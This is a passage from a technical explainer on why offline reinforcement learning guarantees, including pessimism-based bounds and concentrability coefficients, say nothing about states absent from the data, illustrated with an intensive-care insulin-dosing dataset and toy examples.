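# Why offline reinforcement learning guarantees are silent about states outside the data

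## What does offline reinforcement learning promise, and about which states?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to make sequences of decisions. Usually it learns by trial and error, taking an action, observing the result, receiving a numerical score (the reward), and adjusting its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In offline reinforcement learning, the program cannot try actions as it learns and has to work out a decision rule from a fixed record of past decisions and their results.

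The main reason to use offline reinforcement learning is that in many fields the trials would be done on people. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the examples of clinical trials and online education. Patients and students are part of the system there, nobody can simulate them accurately, and an algorithm that experiments freely can do harm, especially early on when it knows little. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, rule out letting a partly trained program treat patients. However, hospitals already have the treatment histories of real patients.

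### Insulin records as a decision problem

Patients in intensive care often receive insulin through a continuous drip, and staff adjust the rate in response to blood glucose readings. *Insulin4RL* (Frost and Harris, 2026) draws 376,310 of these decisions, covering 12,209 adult patients, from an archive of de-identified hospital records.

The standard mathematical model for this problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a distribution of starting states. In the insulin data, a state consists of the patient's recorded age, sex and weight at the time of a glucose reading, and up to 400 events from the past seven days, such as laboratory results and drug doses. The actions are to leave the drip alone, stop it, or change its rate. The reward depends on the next glucose reading, with heavy penalties for values that are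 too low or too high. The transition probabilities, or dynamics, give the likelihood of each next state after a given state and action. Here they depend on the patient's physiology and whatever else is happening on the ward, and no one has an explicit model of them. The distribution of starting states describes which patients go onto a drip, and in what condition.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This assumption fits real patients poorly. Frost and Harris point out that noisy and irregular measurements don't fully show the body's true condition, and they recommend inferring it from the patient's history. Most of the theory leaves out this complication.

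A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state. The ward staff had one in the sense that their habits made some adjustments more likely than others in a given situation. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) likewise defines the behaviour policy, the one that produced the data, as the pattern in how clinicians select treatments, which researchers can estimate from the records. The dataset consists of transitions, each containing a state, the action the staff took, the reward, and the next state. An offline algorithm uses only this dataset to produce a new policy.

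### Value and occupancy

To compare the new policy with the doctors' policy, or with any other, one needs a score. The value function supplies it:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb E_{\pi}\big[r(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,r(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^2\,r(s_2,a_2)+\cdots\mid s_0=s\big]$$

This is the expected total reward from state $s$ onwards under policy $\pi$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Frost and Harris use 0.95 in one version of their experiments, so a reward fourteen decisions ahead counts about half as much as an immediate one. The related quantity $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected total when the first action is $a$ and the policy chooses every later action. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so no value can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 20 when $\gamma$ is 0.95.

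$V^{\pi}$ gives a policy a separate score for each state. Theorists usually reduce these scores to one number by averaging over the starting distribution $\rho$: $V^{\pi}(\rho)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}[V^{\pi}(s)]$. For the drip, this is the expected total reward for a patient drawn at random from those who are put on one.

The average hides what happens along the way. For that, the theory has occupancy, a measure of how often a policy visits each state and action. Chen and colleagues define it as

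$$d^{\pi}(s,a;\rho)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_t=s,\;a_t=a\mid s_0\sim\rho)$$

The formula adds up, over all steps $t$, the probability that the patient is in state $s$ and gets action $a$ at step $t$, discounted as a reward would be. It then multiplies the total by $1-\gamma$ so that the values for all state-action pairs sum to one.

That probability, and so the occupancy, depends on the starting distribution, the policy and the dynamics. In a toy ward with invented numbers, a patient's glucose is high, in range or low, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. At first every patient arrives with high glucose, a gentle dose brings it into range by the next reading, and it stays there. In every row of the table, a patient with low glucose is back in range one reading later.

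| What changes | High | In range | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all arrive high, gentle dose) | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0 |
| Policy: a bolder dose, which sends one in five low | 0.100 | 0.882 | 0.018 |
| Dynamics: the same gentle dose, but more sensitive patients, of whom one in five goes low | 0.100 | 0.882 | 0.018 |
| Starting states: one patient in ten arrives low | 0.090 | 0.900 | 0.010 |

If the record comes from the ward in the top row, it contains no patients with low glucose. Each of the other three wards has some.

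A policy's score, its value from $\rho$, also equals $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average reward under its occupancy. A state with zero occupancy therefore contributes nothing to the score, however badly the policy would act there.

### Unseen actions and unseen states

A dataset can lack an action or a whole state. An unseen action is one the staff never took in a state that does appear in the data. Frost and Harris removed every rate change above 5.5 units per hour as an outlier, so any larger change is an unseen action for every patient in their dataset. An unseen, or uncovered, state is one for which the dataset contains no transitions. The patients in Frost and Harris's dataset are all adults, and age is part of the state, so a six-year-old on an insulin drip would be in an unseen state.

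Under a strict reading of the definition, almost any new patient is an unseen state, because the records draw on 140 possible features and almost no two records will match exactly. Theories for large state spaces address this by adding assumptions that let data from one state support conclusions about another. The definition is clearest when there are few enough states to list.

Research on algorithms has mostly focused on unseen actions, because they cause errors during training. For each recorded step from $s$ to $s'$, many offline methods move their estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards the target $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the action that looks best at the next state. The data include $s'$ but may not include that action being taken there.

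Suppose that at $s'$ the staff only ever held the rate or lowered it, and that these actions are worth 5 and 6. A neural network still outputs a value for raising it, say 9, although the true value is 2, so the maximum is 9 instead of 6. With $\gamma$ at 0.9 and no immediate reward, the target for the preceding state is 8.1, where it should be 5.4. For the state before that it is 7.3, where it should be 4.9, and so on back through the record. The discount shrinks the error at each step, but the maximum also adds new errors because it tends to select overestimates. A program that learned by trial and error would at some point raise the rate, get the bad result and correct the 9. Offline, as Levine and colleagues explain, that correction never comes, and the errors accumulate over the rounds of training.

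In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) trained a standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, on a fixed set of expert data from a simulated running robot. The policy's actual returns were negative, but the learned $Q$-values were so large that they had to be plotted on a logarithmic scale. More data did not fix the problem, which distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) found a similar pattern in a maze, where predicted values rose as the dataset got smaller and poorer, while returns stayed low.

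The usual remedies either keep the new policy close to the behaviour policy or make the value estimates deliberately conservative (*Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, 2025). Much of the theory relies on a version called pessimism, which lowers estimates in proportion to their uncertainty. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) calls conservatism about actions outside the dataset the field's dominant design principle.

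Unseen states usually don't affect training because, as Levine and colleagues explain, the standard algorithms evaluate $Q$ only at states drawn from the data. A shift in which states occur therefore affects the policy only after deployment, and the training run may look normal. Exceptions occur when a record ends at a state where no further decision was logged, or when a method trains on states generated by a learned model.

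The remedies for unseen actions also help little with unseen states. Ni and colleagues define the supported actions at a state as those that occur there in the data with more than some small frequency, so a state absent from the data has no supported actions. They observe that conservative methods rarely train explicitly on such states. The rule "stay close to what the doctors did" gives no guidance for a patient unlike any they treated, such as the six-year-old, but the network will still produce a dose.

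Levine and colleagues illustrate how this can matter after deployment with a simpler problem from work on imitation. Suppose the record marked the correct action at every state, and a program learned to copy those actions with an error rate of $\varepsilon$ on states like the recorded ones. Over $H$ decisions, the best possible bound on the expected number of mistakes still grows like $H^2\varepsilon$, because one mistake can lead to an unfamiliar state, where the error rate $\varepsilon$ no longer applies and more mistakes may follow. If the program can run its own policy and get the correct actions for the states it then reaches, the bound falls to the order of $H\varepsilon$. The insulin episodes average about 28 decisions, so at a one per cent error rate, ignoring constants, the bounds are nearly 8 mistakes and about 0.3.

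### What a guarantee covers

In words, a typical theorem of offline reinforcement learning runs like this: with high probability, the learned policy loses at most a certain amount against a comparator policy, on average over starting states. In symbols, with $\hat\pi$ for the learned policy and $\pi^{c}$ for the comparator, the probability is at least $1-\delta$ that

$$V^{\pi^{c}}(\rho)-V^{\hat\pi}(\rho)\le\varepsilon$$

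"High probability" here means that all but a small share of the datasets the ward might have produced would lead to a policy this good. It does not refer to the odds for a particular patient.

The comparator is often the optimal policy, but sometimes it can be any policy. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) treats the second kind of guarantee as more desirable, since the bound then adapts to how well the data cover the chosen policy. It also gives an example in which no algorithm can achieve this kind of guarantee, because the learner can rely on a suitable description of only the optimal $Q$.

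The difference on the left is the suboptimality. Its bound shrinks as the dataset grows and is larger when data are sparse along the comparator's path. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) requires, for any finite-sample guarantee, that the data sufficiently cover the states and actions relevant to the target policy. The usual measure of coverage is the concentrability coefficient, the largest ratio of the comparator's occupancy to the data distribution. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if the behaviour policy never visits some states that the optimal policy visits, the coefficient is infinite and the data alone cannot support consistent improvement.

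The guarantee covers the starting states, weighted by how often they occur, in the environment that produced the data. Other states count only as far as the two policies being compared reach them from there. Because the guarantee is an average, it can hold even when the learned policy does badly from some starting states. If values can be as high as 20, a policy can lose all of that value for one patient in 200 and still have an average loss of 0.1. The bound that Kumar and colleagues prove for their method, which is designed around unseen actions, is also an average over starting states.

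A guarantee could in principle cover every state. Chen and colleagues note that in an MDP of this kind a single policy is optimal from all states, and they often assess value estimates by the largest error over all starting states. That measure suits a learner with a simulator, which can sample any state and action, but an offline learner has only whatever data the ward recorded.

If the learned policy starts with an ordinary patient, steers them into a condition that nobody recorded and does badly there, the theorem's bound includes that loss because it is part of the policy's value. But the theorem sets no limit on the loss for a patient who begins in such a condition, as the six-year-old would.

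## How do pessimism theorems reach their bounds?

A learner that takes its estimates at face value can go wrong because of sparse data anywhere, including data on actions that no good policy would take. Pessimism theorems avoid this problem, so their guarantees can depend only on the data along the comparator's path. A multi-armed bandit, which has one state and one decision among actions called arms, is enough to show how.

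### Why the best average can mislead

Suppose that for one type of patient there are 21 possible doses, each with a reward between 0 and 1. The staff gave the standard dose 100 times, and it earned 0.5 every time. They tried each of the other twenty doses once. Each of these earns 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, so its true average is 0.25, half that of the standard dose. A greedy learner, which picks the dose with the highest observed average, will choose the standard dose only if all twenty single trials earned 0, which has a probability of $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3 per cent. Otherwise, it will choose a dose that happened to earn 1 in its only trial.

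Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) use this failure case, with different counts, against greedy choice in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*. They also prove that a larger record does not by itself fix the problem. For every record size from 500 trials up, there is a bandit in which the best arm supplies over 90 per cent of the trials on average and greedy choice still has an expected loss of almost 0.3.

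If a single reward has variance 1, the average of $N$ rewards has variance $1/N$. Arms with few trials therefore have the most scattered averages, and the highest average often belongs to one of them. The estimate for any arm fixed in advance is right on average, but the estimate for the chosen arm tends to be too high when the learner uses the same data to estimate the arms and to choose among them. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) call the cause of this error spurious correlation in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*

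A pessimistic learner chooses the arm with the highest average after subtracting a penalty. Rashidinejad and colleagues use

$$b(a)=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\mathcal A|/\delta)}{2N(a)}}$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of arms, $N(a)$ is the number of times the staff tried arm $a$, and $\delta$ is a small probability of failure that the learner accepts. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far the average of $N$ bounded trials strays from its expectation. With $\delta$ at 0.05, the penalty is 0.18 for the standard dose and 1.83 for each of the others. The standard dose then scores 0.32 and a lucky dose scores −0.83, so the learner picks the standard dose.

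A learner that can still run trials usually adds a term like this one instead of subtracting it, because it learns something by trying an uncertain arm. Jiang and Xie describe this online learner as leaving the current data, while the offline learner stays within it.

### Four operations, from the last step to the first

Jin and colleagues extended the idea to sequences of decisions with an algorithm called pessimistic value iteration. In their setting, an episode lasts $H$ steps, each with an undiscounted reward between 0 and 1, so no policy can earn more than $H$. The theorem assumes that the $K$ episodes in the record come from the same MDP in which the new policy will run.

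The algorithm relies on an operation known as the Bellman backup, which gives the expected reward now plus the expected value of the next state:

$$(\mathbb B_h V)(s,a)=\mathbb E\left[r_h+V(s_{h+1})\mid s_h=s,\,a_h=a\right]$$

The learner cannot compute this because it does not know the dynamics. It can only form an estimate $\widehat{\mathbb B}_h$ for each step $h$ from the recorded data, for instance by averaging over the recorded cases of action $a$ in state $s$. It starts at the last step, where there is no future reward to estimate, and works backward.

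1. Estimate: compute $\widehat{\mathbb B}_h\hat V_{h+1}$ for every state and action, using the values already found for the next step.
2. Subtract: take away a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$.
3. Truncate: raise negative results to 0, and lower anything above $H-h+1$, the most that the remaining steps can pay. The result is $\hat Q_h$.
4. Maximise: in each state, choose the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$. That action becomes the policy $\hat\pi_h$, and its score becomes $\hat V_h$.

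The penalty has to be an uncertainty quantifier. This means that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the possible records,

$$\left|(\widehat{\mathbb B}_h\hat V_{h+1})(s,a)-(\mathbb B_h\hat V_{h+1})(s,a)\right|\le\Gamma_h(s,a)\quad\text{for all }s,a,h\text{ at once.}$$

The penalty must be at least as large as the estimation error everywhere, including at state-action pairs with few records or none. When there are few enough states to list, Jin and colleagues' penalty is $\beta/\sqrt{N_h(s,a)+1}$, where $N_h(s,a)$ counts the records of that pair at step $h$, so four times as many records roughly halve the penalty. $\beta$ grows with the size of the problem and the length of the episode. Their general formula applies to linear MDPs and replaces the count with a measure of how much of the data has features similar to the pair's.

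Proving that a penalty qualifies is complicated because $\hat V_{h+1}$ and the estimate of its backup come from the same data, while Hoeffding's inequality and similar results apply to a function chosen independently of the data. Jin and colleagues therefore prove the inequality for every function that $\hat V_{h+1}$ could have been, which makes $\beta$ larger. In a variant of the algorithm, they use a separate part of the data for each step. With $d$ features, this lowers $\beta$ from the order of $dH$ to the order of $\sqrt d\,H$ but leaves less data for each step.

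The table shows a two-step version of the toy ward with invented estimates and penalties. A patient arrives with high glucose and gets a gentle or a bold dose. In the records, glucose was in range after every gentle dose and low after one in five bold doses.

| Step | State | Action | Estimate | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | In range | Hold the rate | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | In range | Raise the rate | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
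| 2 | Low | Stop the drip | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | Low | Raise the rate | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 (truncated from −0.5) |
| 1 | High | Gentle dose | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | High | Bold dose | 0.6 + 0.66 = 1.26 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

The 0.66 is the average value after a bold dose, 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1. The pessimistic policy gives the gentle dose and then holds the rate. Without the penalties, the learner would have given the bold dose and then raised the rate for a patient in range, in both cases choosing the option with less evidence.

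### Splitting the loss into three parts

The proof compares $\hat Q_h$ with the true backup of the learner's own value for the next step. Jin and colleagues call the difference the model evaluation error:

$$\iota_h(s,a)=(\mathbb B_h\hat V_{h+1})(s,a)-\hat Q_h(s,a)$$

It is positive where the learner has underestimated and negative where it has overestimated. For any starting state $x$, the loss against the optimal policy $\pi^*$ is then exactly

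$$V_1^{\pi^*}(x)-V_1^{\hat\pi}(x)=\underbrace{-\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h]}_{\text{spurious correlation}}+\underbrace{\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[\iota_h]}_{\text{intrinsic uncertainty}}+\underbrace{\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[\langle\hat Q_h,\,\pi^*_h-\hat\pi_h\rangle\big]}_{\text{optimisation error}}$$

where each expectation follows the named policy from $x$ in the real environment, and the angle brackets stand for the difference between the average $\hat Q_h$ of the optimal policy's action and that of the learner's.

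The formula comes from adding and subtracting the learner's own estimate $\hat V_1(x)$. This splits the loss into the sum of $V_1^{\pi^*}(x)-\hat V_1(x)$, the amount by which the learner underestimates the optimal policy's value, and $\hat V_1(x)-V_1^{\hat\pi}(x)$, the amount by which it overestimates the value of its own policy. The second difference can be expanded step by step along the learned policy's path from $x$. At step $h$, the estimate differs from the true backup by $\iota_h$. That backup contains the estimate for the next step, which differs from its own backup by $\iota_{h+1}$, and so on until the end of the episode, when only the sum of these errors is left. Expanding the first difference in the same way along the optimal policy's path gives the formula's other two parts.

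Spurious correlation is the total overestimate along the path the learner itself takes. It caused the error in the example of the twenty doses. Because the policy and the errors come from the same data, a greedy learner tends to choose actions whose values it has overestimated. If the policy were independent of the data and the estimates were right on average, this total would average zero.

Intrinsic uncertainty is the sum of the errors along the path of the optimal policy. That policy depends on the environment and not on which patients happened to be in the record, so the errors don't tend to concentrate on its path. Optimisation error is how much higher the learner scores the optimal policy's actions than the ones it chose. It can never be positive, because the learner takes the action with the highest score.

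### What the penalty removes

Suppose that the uncertainty quantifier holds, as it does for all but a share $\delta$ of records. Leaving truncation aside for a moment, $\hat Q_h$ is the estimated backup minus the penalty, so

$$\iota_h=\big(\mathbb B_h\hat V_{h+1}-\widehat{\mathbb B}_h\hat V_{h+1}\big)+\Gamma_h$$

The bracket lies between $-\Gamma_h$ and $\Gamma_h$, so $\iota_h$ lies between 0 and $2\Gamma_h$. Truncation doesn't change these bounds. Raising a negative penalised estimate to 0 cannot push it above the true backup, because rewards and estimated values are never negative. The upper cap never applies, because the penalised estimate is already no higher than the true backup.

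With $\iota_h$ never negative, the learner does not overestimate anywhere, and the spurious correlation is zero or less. The optimisation error is zero or less as well. The intrinsic uncertainty remains, and each of its terms is at most $2\Gamma_h$. This gives the main theorem of Jin and colleagues. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every starting state $x$,

$$V_1^{\pi^*}(x)-V_1^{\hat\pi}(x)\le2\,\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_1(s_1,a_1)+\Gamma_2(s_2,a_2)+\dots+\Gamma_H(s_H,a_H)\big]$$

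where $s_1$ is $x$ and the expectation is over the path of the optimal policy.

The factor of two arises because the estimate may already be too low by $\Gamma_h$, and the learner then subtracts another $\Gamma_h$ on purpose.

The right-hand side of the bound does not include the learned policy's path, although the policy may well visit poorly covered states. It visits them only when the score is high even after the penalty. Because the scores never exceed the true values, the policy's real value is at least $\hat V_1(x)$, which falls short of the optimal value by at most twice the penalties on the optimal path. Jiang and Xie likewise conclude that, for pessimism in general, the guarantee depends only on how far the learner underestimates the optimal policy.

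In the toy ward, suppose that the best policy is to give the gentle dose and hold the rate. The penalties on its path are 0.1 and 0.1, and the bound is 0.4. Suppose instead that the best policy gives the bold dose, then raises the rate for patients in range and stops the drip for those who are low. If one patient in five goes low, its average penalty is $0.7+0.8\times0.6+0.2\times0.3=1.24$ and the bound is 2.48. The total reward over two steps is at most 2, so every policy satisfies that bound. The algorithm and the record are the same in both cases. The bounds differ only because the best policy takes a different path, and the learner cannot determine which case applies.

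Jin and colleagues call this an oracle property: the bound adapts to the optimal path as if that path were known in advance. Poor coverage of a bad action doesn't loosen the bound. The learned policy can therefore outperform the staff who produced the record. If they often gave a poor dose and gave the best one less often but still many times, the poor dose lowers their average outcome, while the bound for the learned policy depends on the count for the best dose.

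The proof does not require $\pi^*$ to be optimal. The learner's action scores at least as high as any other policy's action, and the split holds with any policy in place of $\pi^*$. The same bound therefore holds for every comparator policy at once, with the penalties taken along that policy's own path.

### Coverage as a single number

Jin and colleagues make no assumption about coverage. Their bound depends on the record at hand, and if coverage is poor the right-hand side is large. Rashidinejad and colleagues prefer a rate that anyone can state before seeing the record, and for that they need to describe coverage in advance. They return to the discounted setting, with $S$ states and a record of $N$ transitions, each starting from a state-action pair drawn independently from a distribution $\mu$. The single-policy concentrability coefficient of a policy $\pi$ is the smallest number $C^\pi$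 that satisfies

$$\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\le C^\pi\quad\text{for all }s,a$$

and $C^*$ is its value for the optimal policy. Occupancy and $\mu$ each sum to one, so the coefficient is never below 1, and it equals 1 when the record comes from the comparator itself. In the toy ward, the bolder dose gives low glucose an occupancy of 0.018. If only one transition in a thousand shows such a patient receiving the action that this policy would choose, the ratio there is 18.

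The rate follows from adding up penalties along the comparator's path. A pair with probability $\mu(s,a)$ appears about $N\mu(s,a)$ times in the record, so its penalty is roughly $1/\sqrt{N\mu(s,a)}$. For a comparator that takes one action in each state, and with $d^*(s)$ for its occupancy,

$$\sum_s\frac{d^*(s)}{\sqrt{N\mu(s,\pi^*(s))}}\le\sqrt{\frac{C^*}{N}}\sum_s\sqrt{d^*(s)}\le\sqrt{\frac{SC^*}{N}}$$

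The definition of $C^*$ gives the left inequality, and the right one is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality applied to $S$ numbers that sum to one. The full result also has factors for the horizon. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the expected loss is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{SC^*}{(1-\gamma)^5N}}$$

Of the five powers of $1/(1-\gamma)$ under the root, two come from the size of the penalties, which must scale with the largest possible value. Two more come from adding errors over an effective horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. The last appears because the algorithm splits the data into about $\log N/(1-\gamma)$ parts and uses a fresh part in each round to keep the estimates independent of the values.

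If $C^*$ is within about $1/N$ of 1, so that almost all the data come from the optimal policy, the bound improves to $S/((1-\gamma)^4N)$. The error then shrinks with the number of records as $1/N$ instead of $1/\sqrt{N}$, the same rate as for algorithms that copy an expert.

The coefficient $C^*$ describes the process that produced the record, so even when it is finite, a particular record can by chance lack a pair that the optimal policy needs. Rashidinejad and colleagues analyze this "missing mass" separately for contextual bandits, where there are many kinds of patient and one decision for each. If the record never shows the best action for some kind of patient, the algorithm cannot find it. The resulting loss is at most of the order of $C^*S/N$, because a finite $C^*$ makes it unlikely that the record lacks the best action for a common kind of patient. They add that the ratio condition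 can fail on a small share of the comparator's occupancy, with an extra loss that depends on that share.

The comparator can be any policy here too. Suppose the best policy relies on a rare dose and has a coefficient of 10,000, while a decent policy that a third of the staff followed has a coefficient of 3. The bound on the loss is then about 58 times smaller against the decent policy than against the best one. If the two policies are nearly as good as each other, comparing against the decent one gives the more useful guarantee, and the learner doesn't have to know which comparator gives it.

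### Theorems that held at every state

Most earlier theorems required uniform coverage. One form bounds the largest $C^\pi$ over all policies, so the data must include everything any policy could reach. Another requires $\mu(s,a)$ to be at least some $\mu_{\min}$ for every state and action, reachable or not.

Splitting the loss into parts shows why these theorems needed such strong assumptions about the data. Without a penalty, the spurious correlation remains, and its size depends on where the learned policy goes. Nobody knows that in advance, so the data have to provide good coverage everywhere.

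With a coverage assumption, Jin and colleagues prove a guarantee for their algorithm that holds from any starting state. When the states can be listed, they assume that each state-action pair turns up at each step with at least some fixed fraction of the probability it would have if all pairs were equally likely. This puts every state in the data, which is why the guarantee applies from every starting state. Once $K$ is large enough, the loss is at most of the order of $d^{3/2}H^2/\sqrt K$, where $d$ is the number of pairs.

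Real records rarely meet that condition. Frost and Harris removed all the large rate changes from their insulin data, so those data fail it. Even where the condition holds, $\mu_{\min}$ can be unfavourably small. With 1,000 states and ten actions, it is at most 1/10,000. Uniform coverage implies a finite $C^*$ of at most $1/\mu_{\min}$, but a finite $C^*$ doesn't require the data to cover states that the optimal policy avoids. By requiring coverage for one policy instead of all policies, theorists got a condition that real data might satisfy but gave up the claim about every state.

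### What no algorithm can avoid

Jin and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which limits what any algorithm can achieve. Their hard case has a starting state with several actions and two further states. After the first action, the episode moves to one of those two states and stays there. One gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step and the other gives 0. Either $b_1$ or $b_2$ is the action most likely to reach the rewarding state, and the learner has to work out which from the data.

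Suppose the record contains 48 trials of each action. With the probabilities used in the proof, the better action reaches the rewarding state 51.6 per cent of the time and every other action 48.4 per cent. Over 48 trials that is a difference of 1.5 successes, while chance alone moves each count by about 3.5. The two possible environments therefore produce nearly the same records, so any algorithm must choose wrongly at least a quarter of the time in at least one of them. A wrong choice loses 0.03 in expected reward for each remaining step. The proof shrinks the gap between the actions in proportion to one over the square root of the number of trials, so a larger record never makes the better action easier to identify. The unavoidable loss therefore shrinks at the same rate as the penalty.

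Formally, for any algorithm there is a linear MDP, a starting state and a dataset for which the loss, divided by the uncertainty summed along the optimal path, is on average at least a fixed constant. "Uncertainty" here means the penalty without the factor $\beta$. So no algorithm can have a bound that is always of a smaller order than that sum, and the upper bound matches that sum except for $\beta$.

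This result concerns a worst case that the theorists construct. The proof also assumes that each of the two candidate actions has at least four trials, and that the two counts are within a constant factor of each other. Because the counts are comparable, the example cannot separate the effect of having little data on the best action from the effect of having little data on its rival. It does not cover actions or states with no data.

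The lower bound of Rashidinejad and colleagues contains the coverage explicitly. Among all MDPs with a coefficient of at most $C^*$, and for $\gamma$ of at least 0.5, the worst-case expected loss of any algorithm is at least of the order of

$$\frac{S}{(1-\gamma)^2N}+\sqrt{\frac{S(C^*-1)}{(1-\gamma)^3N}}$$

up to a ceiling of $1/(1-\gamma)$. This does establish that poor coverage of the optimal policy hurts every algorithm, and by how much. The corresponding bound for bandits, when $C^*$ is at least 2, is of the order of $\sqrt{C^*/N}$, with a ceiling of 1. The two meet when $C^*$ reaches $N$, which is the point where one would expect to find the best arm about once in the whole record.

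### Is pessimism the best that the data allow?

The lower bound that Jin and colleagues prove leaves open that some other algorithm does better on a particular dataset, and it matches their upper bound only up to $\beta$. Their conclusion that the learned policy is the "best effort" for a given dataset, since no other policy can do better, is therefore stronger than what they prove. In their appendix, a version of their algorithm with a penalty designed for the hard family above has a bound on that family that is smaller by a factor of about $HA$, where $A$ is the number of actions. That factor is 280 with 28 steps and ten actions. They count both versions as minimax optimal, meaning that each version's worst-case loss matches the lower bound up to such factors.

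Rashidinejad and colleagues show that a cruder method can beat the pessimistic rule. In a bandit with $C^*$ below 2, the best arm accounts for more than half of the trials on average, so picking the most frequently tried arm fails with a probability that falls exponentially in $N$. With its usual setting of $\delta$, the pessimistic rule improves only polynomially in $N$ in some such bandits. They also prove that no setting of $\delta$ is optimal both for $C^*$ below 2 and for larger $C^*$.

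This advantage disappears when there are several states. Copying the most common action in each state can leave a loss of $C^*-1$ however large the record becomes, because the staff may usually choose the wrong treatment for one kind of patient. In contextual bandits with at least two contexts, pessimism is optimal up to logarithmic factors for every $C^*$. In MDPs, its dependence on $C^*$ is optimal when $C^*$ is very close to 1 or clearly above it, and is conjectured to be optimal in between.

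The best choice also depends on the criterion. Jiang and Xie note that a learner that maximises its worst-case return can choose a different arm from one that minimises its worst-case regret, the shortfall against the best arm. Suppose the data show that arm A's expected reward is between 0.4 and 0.5 and arm B's is between 0.3 and 1. A pessimistic learner picks A, which earns at least 0.4. A learner that minimises worst-case regret picks B, because B can fall short of A by at most 0.2, whereas A could fall short of B by 0.6. A hospital would probably want A, while someone choosing which advertisement to show might prefer B.

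### Sharper rates since 2021

Between the upper and lower bounds of Rashidinejad and colleagues there was a gap of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ in the number of samples, or a factor of 400 when $\gamma$ is 0.95. Later work closed it. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) gives the optimal number of samples for a loss of $\varepsilon$, up to logarithms, as

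$$\frac{SC^*_{\text{clipped}}}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

and credits it to an earlier analysis of a model-based algorithm, which first estimates the dynamics and then plans pessimistically. "Clipped" means that the coefficient caps the comparator's occupancy at $1/S$ before dividing by $\mu$, so frequently visited states need less data than the original ratio demands. With 1,000 states, a coefficient of 2 and a target loss of 1 out of a possible 20, the formula comes to about 16 million transitions, ignoring constants. The 2021 rate came to 6.4 billion.

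Chen and colleagues add that much of the earlier theory was sharp only once the number of samples exceeded an enormous threshold. Model-based algorithms now reach the optimal rate without that restriction. It is not yet known whether model-free methods, which estimate values directly and need less memory, can do so across all regimes. These sharp results are mostly for problems whose states can be listed.

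Recent progress in most of the theory has come from extending the single-policy condition to harder problems. The entropic-risk paper replaces average return with an objective that penalises risk at each step. Existing proofs rely on the mean of a sum being the sum of the means, a property the new objective lacks. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) considers learners that see only one outcome for a whole episode, such as whether the patient recovered, and keeps single-policy coverage as an assumption. It describes earlier work that converts such outcomes into estimated rewards for each step. How much the conversion weakens the guarantee depends on coverage of individual state-action pairs, which is much easier to achieve than coverage of entire episodes. For more general, nonlinear outcomes, learning may be intractable even with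 coverage, according to the paper.

When the state space is so large that the learner needs a family of functions to represent values, guarantees that assume less data coverage make stronger assumptions about that family. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory, presents a guarantee against any covered policy under Bellman completeness, the assumption that the backup of any function in the family is also in the family. Assuming that the family can represent the value function of a single policy is not enough, because algorithms evaluate many policies on the way to the final one, and errors build up if the family cannot represent their values.

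Coverage requirements can also be stricter. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (2025) studies the long-run average reward. Its guarantee requires data on the transient states a policy passes through, as well as the states where it ends up. The algorithm is again pessimistic, but where the penalty would push an estimate too low, it assumes instead that the worst-valued state comes next. The proof again shows that the learned policy's value is at least its estimate.

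None of these results removes the coverage condition. Clipping relaxes $C^*$ the most of any of them, but it caps only the numerator, so the clipped coefficient is still infinite if the comparator visits even one state-action pair that has zero probability under the data distribution.

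## What do the theorems imply at a state the data never contains?

An infinite coefficient makes the theorem inapplicable, but the algorithm still returns an action for every state. When the states can be listed, one can work out these actions by hand.

### A tie between all the actions

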